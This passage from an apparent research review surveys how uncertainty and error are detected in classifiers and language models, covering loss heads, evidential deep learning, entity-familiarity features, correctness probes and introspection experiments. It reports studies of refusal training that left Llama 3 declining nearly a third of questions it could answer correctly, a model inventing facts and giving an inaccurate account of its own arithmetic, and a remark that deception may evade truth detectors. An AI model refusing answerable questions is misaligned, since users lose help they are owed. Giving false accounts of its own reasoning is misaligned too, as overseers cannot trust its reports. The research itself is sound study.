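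A loss head is also useful when nobody can retrain the main model, for example because a hospital bought it from a company. The hospital can collect its own labels, train a loss predictor on them and refer the lesions with a high predicted loss to a doctor. Because the new labels are outside information, they may reveal errors that the original training set couldn't. A loss predictor that also reads an external representation may find errors that can't be detected from the model's own activations.

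### When the answer is one half

The equivalence fails at p = 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. The squared loss is then 0.25 whatever the label, which matches the self-estimate, so no loss predictor can do better. But the answer may be badly wrong. If 90% of the lesions scored at 0.5 are benign, answering 0.9 would reduce the average loss from 0.25 to 0.09.

Answers near one half are almost as uninformative. At p = 0.55, with 90% of the lesions benign, the self-estimate is off by only 0.035, although the right answer would reduce the loss by 0.12. So the main head may have missed something even if a loss head detects nothing. These errors aren't blind spots, though, because the network's confidence is low.

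### Tests on bank customers

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets of bank customers, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They defined 13 subgroups in one and 15 in the other by combining features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of base model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and four kinds of loss predictor, each of which received both the input and the base model's prediction. For each base model, they recorded the largest calibration error in any subgroup.

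The larger this error was, the larger the loss predictors' advantage tended to be. When the loss predictor was a neural network, this pattern also held across the subgroups of the three poorly calibrated kinds of model (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes). The other three kinds of model, including neural networks, were well calibrated, and the loss predictor had a negligible advantage on them, even within subgroups.

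This supports the theory, but only on two tables of customer records. The researchers chose the subgroups in advance, whereas the theorem's tests come from the loss predictors. The experiment therefore checks a looser relationship than the one they proved. None of the loss predictors read internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much information in its activations a larger network leaves unused.

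### A group that nobody labelled

All these guarantees are averages over the distribution that supplied the labels. Suppose a third group of lesions, all marked with ink, reaches the clinic after training. Only 10% of them are benign, but the classifier gives them the same 90% probability of being benign as the others. Their average loss is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

The labelled data contain no examples from group 3, so that group doesn't affect the multicalibration error or any loss predictor's advantage. A classifier that is correct on groups 1 and 2 is perfectly multicalibrated on those data, whatever it predicts for group 3. The loss head has the same problem, because its training loss doesn't depend on its output for inked lesions.

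If the network gives inked lesions the same representation as group 1, a head that reads that representation must output about 0.09. If the representations differ, the head's output depends on how it extrapolates. It might drift towards the best constant guess, as the outputs of many networks do on unfamiliar inputs. For a head trained on the first row of the table, that constant is the average loss of 0.25, about a third of the true loss.

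Rare groups are nearly as hard to catch as absent ones, because they barely change an average over all the labelled data. A loss head therefore helps find kinds of error that already have enough labelled examples.

### Networks trained to output their own lack of knowledge

A network might do better on group 3 if it could also output how uncertain its estimate of each group's rate is. A single probability can't express this uncertainty, because it doesn't separate noise in the labels from a lack of data. A second-order network instead outputs a distribution over possible rates. In evidential deep learning, the best-known version, the output for a yes-or-no question is a pair of positive numbers, α and β, which work like counts of the evidence on each side. The predicted rate is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the total grows. With counts of 9 and 1, the predicted rate is 0.9 with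 a standard deviation of about 0.09. With counts of 900 and 100, the predicted rate is still 0.9, but the standard deviation is about 0.009.

Training the network to output the right total is difficult. Each training example normally has one label, and developers have tried two ways of scoring a distribution against it. One is to score only the distribution's mean. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, point out that this leaves no unique solution. Counts of 1 and 1 have the same loss as counts of 500 and 500, because both have a mean of 0.5.

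The other way is to average the loss over all the rates in the distribution. For squared loss, this average is

(y − mean)² + variance

so a wider distribution always costs more, and the best variance is zero. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that a network which minimises such a loss pretends to be certain however little data it has. After ten tosses of a coin with five heads, its output is a single rate of 0.5, just as it would be after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads.

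A different loss would not fix this if it still compared a reported distribution with a single outcome. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, and another considers every rate of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so any given report about the rate has the same expected loss for both. The same reports are therefore best for both forecasters, but their honest reports differ, so no such loss can make honesty the only best policy for both.

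*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches this conclusion for classification and for predicting numbers. Its theorem as printed also rules out, under certain conditions, losses for which an honest report only ties for best. That appears to be too strong, because squared loss applied to the mean of the reported distribution meets the first set of conditions, and no report beats an honest one under it. But every report with the same mean does equally well, so this loss still doesn't reward the network for outputting the right width.

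### The penalty that sets the width

Most evidential methods penalize narrow distributions, with a strength λ that the developer chooses, and this penalty largely determines the width. Suppose half the tosses of a coin are heads, the loss is the averaged squared loss, and the penalty applies to every toss. The best output then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for λ = 0.01, 0.21 for λ = 0.1 and 0.28 for λ = 1, calculated from the general solution in the 2022 paper. Complete ignorance would give 0.29. These figures are the same whether there are ten tosses or 100,000.

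In the same paper's simulation, the uncertainty did shrink with more data. With λ = 0.1, the entropy of the output for a fair coin fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, on a scale where about 10 bits means complete ignorance. These numbers fit a penalty that counts once for the whole dataset, which is closer to ordinary Bayesian inference than the paper's formula, where it counts once per toss. The entropy still depended on λ. After 1,000 tosses, it was 4.9 bits with λ = 0.1 and 8.2 bits with λ = 10. It was almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, although 1,000 tosses determine that coin's rate more than twice as precisely as the fair coin's.

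To measure the uncertainty that an evidential network should output, Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained a small ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference. The inputs were single numbers, and the training data covered only the lower half of their range. Without a penalty, the evidential network trained on the averaged loss gave almost no spread. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the spread was wider but still far from the reference spread, especially in the half without data. Penalties up to 0.5 didn't change this much. When they scored only the mean, 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples gave very different counts.

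They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total that the network can distribute over its training examples. The total is arbitrary, but the distribution may still be informative. A detector only has to rank inputs, which may explain why evidential methods often do well at detecting unfamiliar ones. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts this compromise in modeling which search results people click, using a penalty with early stopping and treating the result as a rough proxy for uncertainty.

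The proxy has other weaknesses. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal vanishes for examples to which the network assigns no evidence, so the network doesn't learn from the examples where it most needs to. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) cites a result by Shen and colleagues that the output still depends on the penalty even with unlimited data. The penalty therefore distorts the estimates of both label noise and missing knowledge.

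### Several labels for the same input

More labels per input can supply some of the missing information. Suppose two doctors independently label each lesion, and each doctor has a 0.9 chance of calling a lesion benign in group 1 and a 0.5 chance in group 2. The classifier answers 0.7 for both groups. Both doctors choose "benign" for 81% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, an average of 53%. If every lesion had a rate of 0.7, they would both do so for only 49%. The difference of 4 percentage points equals the variance of the true rates, 0.2² = 0.04. We can tell from this difference that the classifier has given the same answer to different kinds of lesion, even if nobody knows which lesion belongs to which group.

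*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea into a method with guarantees. If a network meets the method's condition, its estimate of label noise matches the true average noise among inputs with the same prediction. The method needs several independent labels for each input, which crowd workers or another model can provide but which are often unavailable in medicine. The data it needs also grows steeply with the number of classes and the number of labels per input. The paper leaves open how to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Pairs of labels cover only the lesions that doctors have labelled, so they provide no information about the inked lesions in group 3.

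## How language models represent what they do not know

A language model trained only to continue text gets no labels marking what it does not know, but some of its activations differ between names it can recall facts about and names it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such activations in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. Changing these activations could make the model decline to answer a question or invent an answer.

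### Features for known and unknown names

The researchers first tested what the model knew by having it complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a name that was not in its training data.

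Next they looked for features that respond to only one of the two groups. They ran the activations at the last token of each name through sparse autoencoders and gave every feature a score:

separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

The researchers wanted a general signal rather than one specific to, say, obscure films, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth loses to one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text. Reversing the subtraction gives the best feature for known names. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

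The "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often. This test is imperfect because some of the titles may have appeared in older text.

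To test whether a model uses its features for known and unknown names, researchers steered it by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline when it lacks the information. The model declined some of the questions without steering, and almost all of them, whatever the type of name, when the researchers added the "unknown" direction. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, it replaced a refusal with an invented answer about a player who doesn't exist.

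The near-total refusal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, and no direction reaches that strength in normal use. A second experiment is better evidence about normal use. When the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering had smaller effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

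The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before any chat training. Pretraining had therefore already produced the signal, and chat training seems to have connected it to refusals.

The same features affect how the model looks up facts. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in a text. In later layers, it copies facts about a subject from the position of its name to the position of the answer. Known names received more of this attention than unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the attention even to a known name, so less information about the name could reach the answer.

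The researchers had chosen these features for separating names, so they searched again for features that separate right answers from wrong ones. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, left out every question it declined, and compared its activations just before each answer. The best feature detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on news reports with undisclosed details, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The test covered only films, cities and songs, because the model declined almost every question about players.

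### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024. The researchers broke the model's activations into features and traced which features strengthen or suppress which others. They had expected the model to answer unless something stopped it, but found the opposite:

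1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which lead the model to reply that it lacks the information. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
2. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. The model answers if the suppression is strong enough and otherwise declines.

The model answered "basketball" when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It apologised and declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

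The mechanism can also fail when researchers don't intervene. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's had. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this suppression when asked about a less famous researcher.

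This mechanism has its own blind spot, because the features register that the subject is familiar but not whether the model knows the particular fact the user is asking for. To catch the Karpathy error, the model would need a signal for whether it has stored his papers. Storing such a signal for every kind of fact about every name would run into the memory limit that Guo and Li describe.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

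Other features can produce an "I don't know". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company presents as preliminary work, reports that when a researcher instructed the same model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. The model correctly answered 3√3 when it was told to act as a graduate student or given no role.

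Features for role-playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" response, as did a feature for problems that can't easily be solved. The second feature was also active for the graduate student persona, so it couldn't cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered even as a preschooler. A model can therefore say "I don't know" because of the persona it is playing, even when it is able to answer.

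### Errors about familiar subjects

If these internal signals reflect how familiar a subject is, detectors that read them should catch errors about unfamiliar subjects and miss many about familiar ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata.

Researchers sorted each model's errors by how much the model had relied on the subject's name. They blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated error, because the model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago and applies it to the wrong question. (The paper says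 that Obama studied in Chicago, as an example of a right answer based on the same link, but he actually taught there.) An invented birthplace for an obscure person is an unassociated error.

Llama 3 gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The model's internal representations were much alike for associated errors and right answers. The vectors for the subject's name were about equally long for both, but in the middle layers they were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Kang and colleagues found a similar but larger shrinkage on unfamiliar images.

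The difference was larger at the last token. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the vectors was about 0.5 for unassociated errors but 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) When the model adds little information about the subject, the vectors mostly reflect the wording the questions share.

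Cheang and colleagues then tried five detectors, training each separately for the two kinds of error. The first three are probes, and the figures are AUROCs for separating errors from right answers:

| Detector reads | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
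| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

This result follows partly from how the errors were sorted. Associated errors are defined as those that resemble right answers on one internal measure, so detectors that read related measures were likely to do worse on them. The last row is an independent check because it uses Wikipedia page views rather than anything inside the model. In that row, associated errors concern subjects about as popular as those of the right answers. The best probe still did better than chance on associated errors, so the activations contain a little information about correctness beyond familiarity.

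Associated errors matter most for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of Llama 3's errors on the most-viewed subjects, compared with about 1% on the least-viewed. Among the most-viewed subjects, Llama 3 made an associated error on 14% of statements and an unassociated one on 34%. Among the least-viewed, the figures were 1% and 94%.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 to decline questions, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to keep. Afterwards it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was no higher than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Even after training on associated errors, the model still declined only 33% of new ones.

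If we apply the rates from the first version to the full set of statements and assume that the remaining answers stay the same, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 29% to 51%. But the share of errors that are associated also rises, from 16% to 43%, and the errors left are harder to detect.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

A correctness probe doesn't depend on anyone finding the right feature in advance. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, describe the standard method:

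1. Ask the model many questions and record its activations h at one layer, usually at the last token of each answer.
2. Have another language model compare each answer with a reference answer and label it right or wrong.
3. Find the weights θ and the constant b for which the formula below best predicts the labels.
4. Test the probe on questions it hasn't trained on.

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

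The probe measures how far an activation vector extends along a single direction, θ. The farther it extends, the higher the estimated probability that the answer is right.

Such probes can work well on new questions from the same task, even before the model starts its answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming tasks and labelled each attempt by whether the code passed its tests. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave only 0.66, so the probe seems to measure more than the tendency of longer prompts to be harder.

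Scores on small test sets are less dependable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe to predict success on mathematics problems, choosing the layer and token position that worked best on validation problems. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probe scored 0.85 in validation and 0.86 in the final test on MATH, a large collection of problems. On AIME, a harder competition, it scored 0.76 in validation but 0.29 on the 30 test problems. Choosing the best of many settings inflates validation scores, and a few unusual problems can greatly change the score on such a small test.

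A probe that reads only the prompt measures the model's chance of answering the question correctly. It gives the same score whatever answer the model then produces, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one sampled for the same question.

### From one task to another

Probes often do much worse on tasks they weren't trained on. According to a review by Azizian and colleagues, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes on a wide variety of question-answering datasets in 2024 and found that the probes failed to generalise. Even small changes to the input can reduce accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann found, according to the same review, that a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones lost about 20% of its accuracy when the statements contained negations.

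Azizian and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models and seven datasets. Probes carried over among three sets of general factual questions, but not reliably between these and biology questions or arithmetic. Probes trained on six datasets also performed substantially worse when tested on the seventh. When the researchers plotted the activations, the datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks.

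The paper attributes the failures to the angle between the probes' directions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for two of the factual datasets had a similarity above 0.7. Its title overstates this by calling the directions orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of the paper's main model would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The similarity of two probes explained only about 35% of the variation in how well they transferred between datasets.

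Other studies found probes that do carry over to other datasets to some extent. *ICR Probe* (2025) uses the changes each layer makes to the activations, not the activations themselves. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, its AUROC was always at least 0.66, better than two earlier probes. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions, using only activations from before the answer. In three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on several other sets of knowledge questions.

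*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reconciles these results by proposing that models have both general and task-specific directions for truth. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1 unit along a direction that all tasks share and by 2 units along a direction specific to each task, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction:

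| Probe | AUROC on task A | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task A | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Trained on task B | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Reads only the shared direction | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first two probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, although a shared direction exists. A probe trained on many tasks would approach the third row. It would work on a new task, but clearly less well than a probe trained on that task, so researchers could describe the same result as success or failure.

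*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the general directions were worse than the task-specific ones at changing the model's behaviour. One explanation it offers is that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a single direction. It warns that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

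The direction shared between sets of factual questions may represent familiarity with the subject, which would help a probe on all of those sets but little on arithmetic. The trivia results are compatible with this, as are the errors that Cheang and colleagues' probes missed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected invented names in other models' text, which raises the question of whether a model's own activations provide any information that an outside observer lacks.

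### Stated confidence and abstention

A user normally sees only what the model writes, not its features or probe scores. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to estimate their own chances of answering correctly. Azizian and colleagues report that these estimates got worse on tasks left out of the fine-tuning, but still generalised fairly well.

Without such training, a model's statements can reveal less about what it knows than its activations do. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It favoured "yes" even for names it had no facts about. Steering with the "known" and "unknown" directions shifted its answers the expected way, but only slightly, even though the same "unknown" direction could make the model decline nearly every question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found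 that their probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

Researchers usually score factual answers by accuracy, which does not measure whether a model can recognise when it may be wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives all its wrong answers with 95% confidence, while the second marks 30 of its 40 wrong answers as guesses. Both score 60%, but a user can avoid most of the second model's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises research on hallucination for relying on accuracy.

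One proposal is to choose questions so that researchers know in advance whether the model can have the information, and then to judge whether its response was appropriate. Some of the questions concern facts that may have changed since training. Others ask for a value missing from a document the model has just received, so any specific answer must be an invention. The second kind is easy to score because nobody has to find out what the model learned in training. But a model could do well on it by checking the document, without any ability to judge its own memory.

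A high abstention rate does not by itself show that a model detects gaps in its knowledge, because the model might simply have a low threshold for declining. A test therefore has to include questions the model can answer. After refusal training, Llama 3 had an 82% refusal rate on unassociated errors, but it also gave up nearly a third of its right answers.

### Reports of injected thoughts

A model's stated confidence could be unreliable because the model has no access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers tested for such access by telling a model that they might inject a "thought" and asking whether it detected one. They added a vector for a known concept to the model's activations in some trials and nothing in the control trials.

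*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes recognise when a concept vector has been injected and name the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified a vector for text in capital letters. It reported an injected thought at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Some other models did this too, but less often.

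Control trials are essential because a model that always claims to detect something would be right whenever there was an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used prompts that told the model half the trials would be controls. Scoring also has to separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. Under the rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that reports an injected thought about an unrelated concept hasn't identified the injected one. If the model denies any injection but mentions that it is having its usual thoughts about the injected word, the response doesn't count as detection.

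A study from July 2026 examined which internal states Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J, which converts an activation vector h into a ranking of words:

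lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W is the model's usual last step, which turns a final representation into a score for every token. The top words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The researchers then split a concept's vector into two parts, a combination of a few of the lens's word directions and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

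Researchers compared a small and a large part of a model's representation of a concept. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item. Swapping only the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping only the large part, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%, and even that effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the small part at later layers. A model's reports about a concept therefore depend on a small share of the information it has about that concept.

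The model can also use information without making it available for a report. The researchers gave it a passage about past events and asked it either to predict the next word or to state when the events took place. Its answer fitted the past tense in both cases, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question asked about time. The experiment didn't test signals for unknown names, but such a signal could also influence an answer without being reportable, which would help explain why probes do better than stated confidence.

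A model can report an internal state accurately and still be wrong about its cause. In one trial, the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, although they had injected none. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already ranked "elephant" near the top while the model was processing the question, so the word did reflect an internal state, but one the researchers had not injected.

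A language model's explanation of its own calculation can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of adding.

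A model with perfect access to its own states still couldn't detect all its errors. An injected thought is a disturbance that the experimenter adds, whereas an error of association comes from the same process as a right answer. If a model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, it could truthfully report that it recognises his name and strongly links him with Chicago, but that report wouldn't show that the answer is wrong.

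## Whether inside access beats an outside observer

A probe can predict a language model's errors from its activations even if all the information it uses was already in the question. To test whether the activations add anything, researchers train two detectors on the same record of the model's right and wrong answers. One uses the model's own activations, and the other uses only the question or a different model's activations for that question. If the first detector is clearly better, the model contains information about its errors that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

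### Difficulty as a shortcut

A probe can seem to detect errors when it detects only how hard the questions are. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that only tells hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.81 for separating right answers from wrong ones. But it can do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

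*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that studies using hidden states to predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed may be detecting problem difficulty instead. Some of these studies report AUROCs above 0.9, but few controlled for difficulty, and other work shows that probes can decode it directly from hidden states.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included question difficulty in its baseline, and hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to that baseline across questions. They could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. The text the model had already written may explain some of this, and an outside observer can read that text too.

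In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), outside classifiers that read simple features of the text also matched or beat a model's stated confidence on three of six benchmarks. The paper measured confidence by asking the model 20 times whether it could answer a question and taking the share of "yes" replies. Some versions of the classifiers also read the model's reasoning or its answer, so they had more information than the question alone.

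### Predicting a model's behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access concerns behaviour rather than errors. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about hypothetical prompts, for example what the second character of their answer would be. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first, and tested both on new datasets:

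| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

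Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then reads off the property it was asked to predict, which would not help it detect errors. A model that would wrongly give Chicago as Obama's birthplace could correctly predict that the second letter of its answer is "h" without any sign that the answer is false. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o on a task closer to judging reliability, predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

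Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out a weakness in comparing such different models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself best without any special access. They therefore tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

One study measured a model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. The other came from asking the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. The study then compared model A's stated preferences with model B's probabilities. The match improved as A and B became more similar, but there was no additional improvement when A and B were the same model.

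This is evidence against privileged access, but *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that the evidence rests on null results. A small effect could have gone undetected. The study also used models that had not been trained in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before such training.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar result for sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A different model could infer the temperature from the prompt and the generated text as accurately as the model that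 wrote the text.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies, because a very similar model might have explained the behaviour just as well.

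### Labels that the input already gives away

In some experiments, researchers ask a model to report directly on its hidden states. In one, they gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly its layers favoured the stored fact or the false one. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a classifier to predict the same groups using only the initial word vectors of two names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

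For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time on one set of labels and 50% on the other, compared with 48% and 42% for the model itself. For Llama 3 70B, the two accuracies were closer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model had 30 examples and the classifier could learn from several hundred. But it shows that a correct report doesn't require access to hidden states.

Singh and colleagues also repeated the injected-thought experiment and added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway. The researchers conclude that the reports reflect something unusual in the model's state, not an intervention in particular. This counts against introspection in their strict sense, but a general signal for unusual states could still help detect unfamiliar inputs, though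 the experiment doesn't test this.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time.

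These two figures are weak evidence on their own. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always guesses "right" would score about the same. The pattern across both models is more informative. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama and Qwen predicted each model's errors about equally well. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models better, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

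They then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. On average, it had an AUROC 0.041 higher than predictors trained on a single model's record, and its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher. For Gemma3-27B, the results were:

| Predictor of Gemma's errors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own probability that its answer is right | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Gemma's record | 0.811 |
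| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.865 |

The shared predictor was trained on eight times as many records as a single-model predictor, which may explain some of its advantage. Even so, records from other models evidently help predict Gemma's errors.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons can hide privileged access. Models often fail on the same questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict many of Llama's errors by predicting Gemma's. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of these models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

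On the full test sets, probes that read a model's own activations had little or no advantage over probes that read another model's. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave slightly better predictions on factual questions but not on mathematics.

The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a version of the test with a fourth, larger model, the statistically significant gains in AUROC averaged only 0.015 to 0.034 across layers. The paper's percentages imply that probes on a model's own activations scored about 0.49 to 0.57 in those cases, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the best layer, they scored about 0.53 to 0.59.

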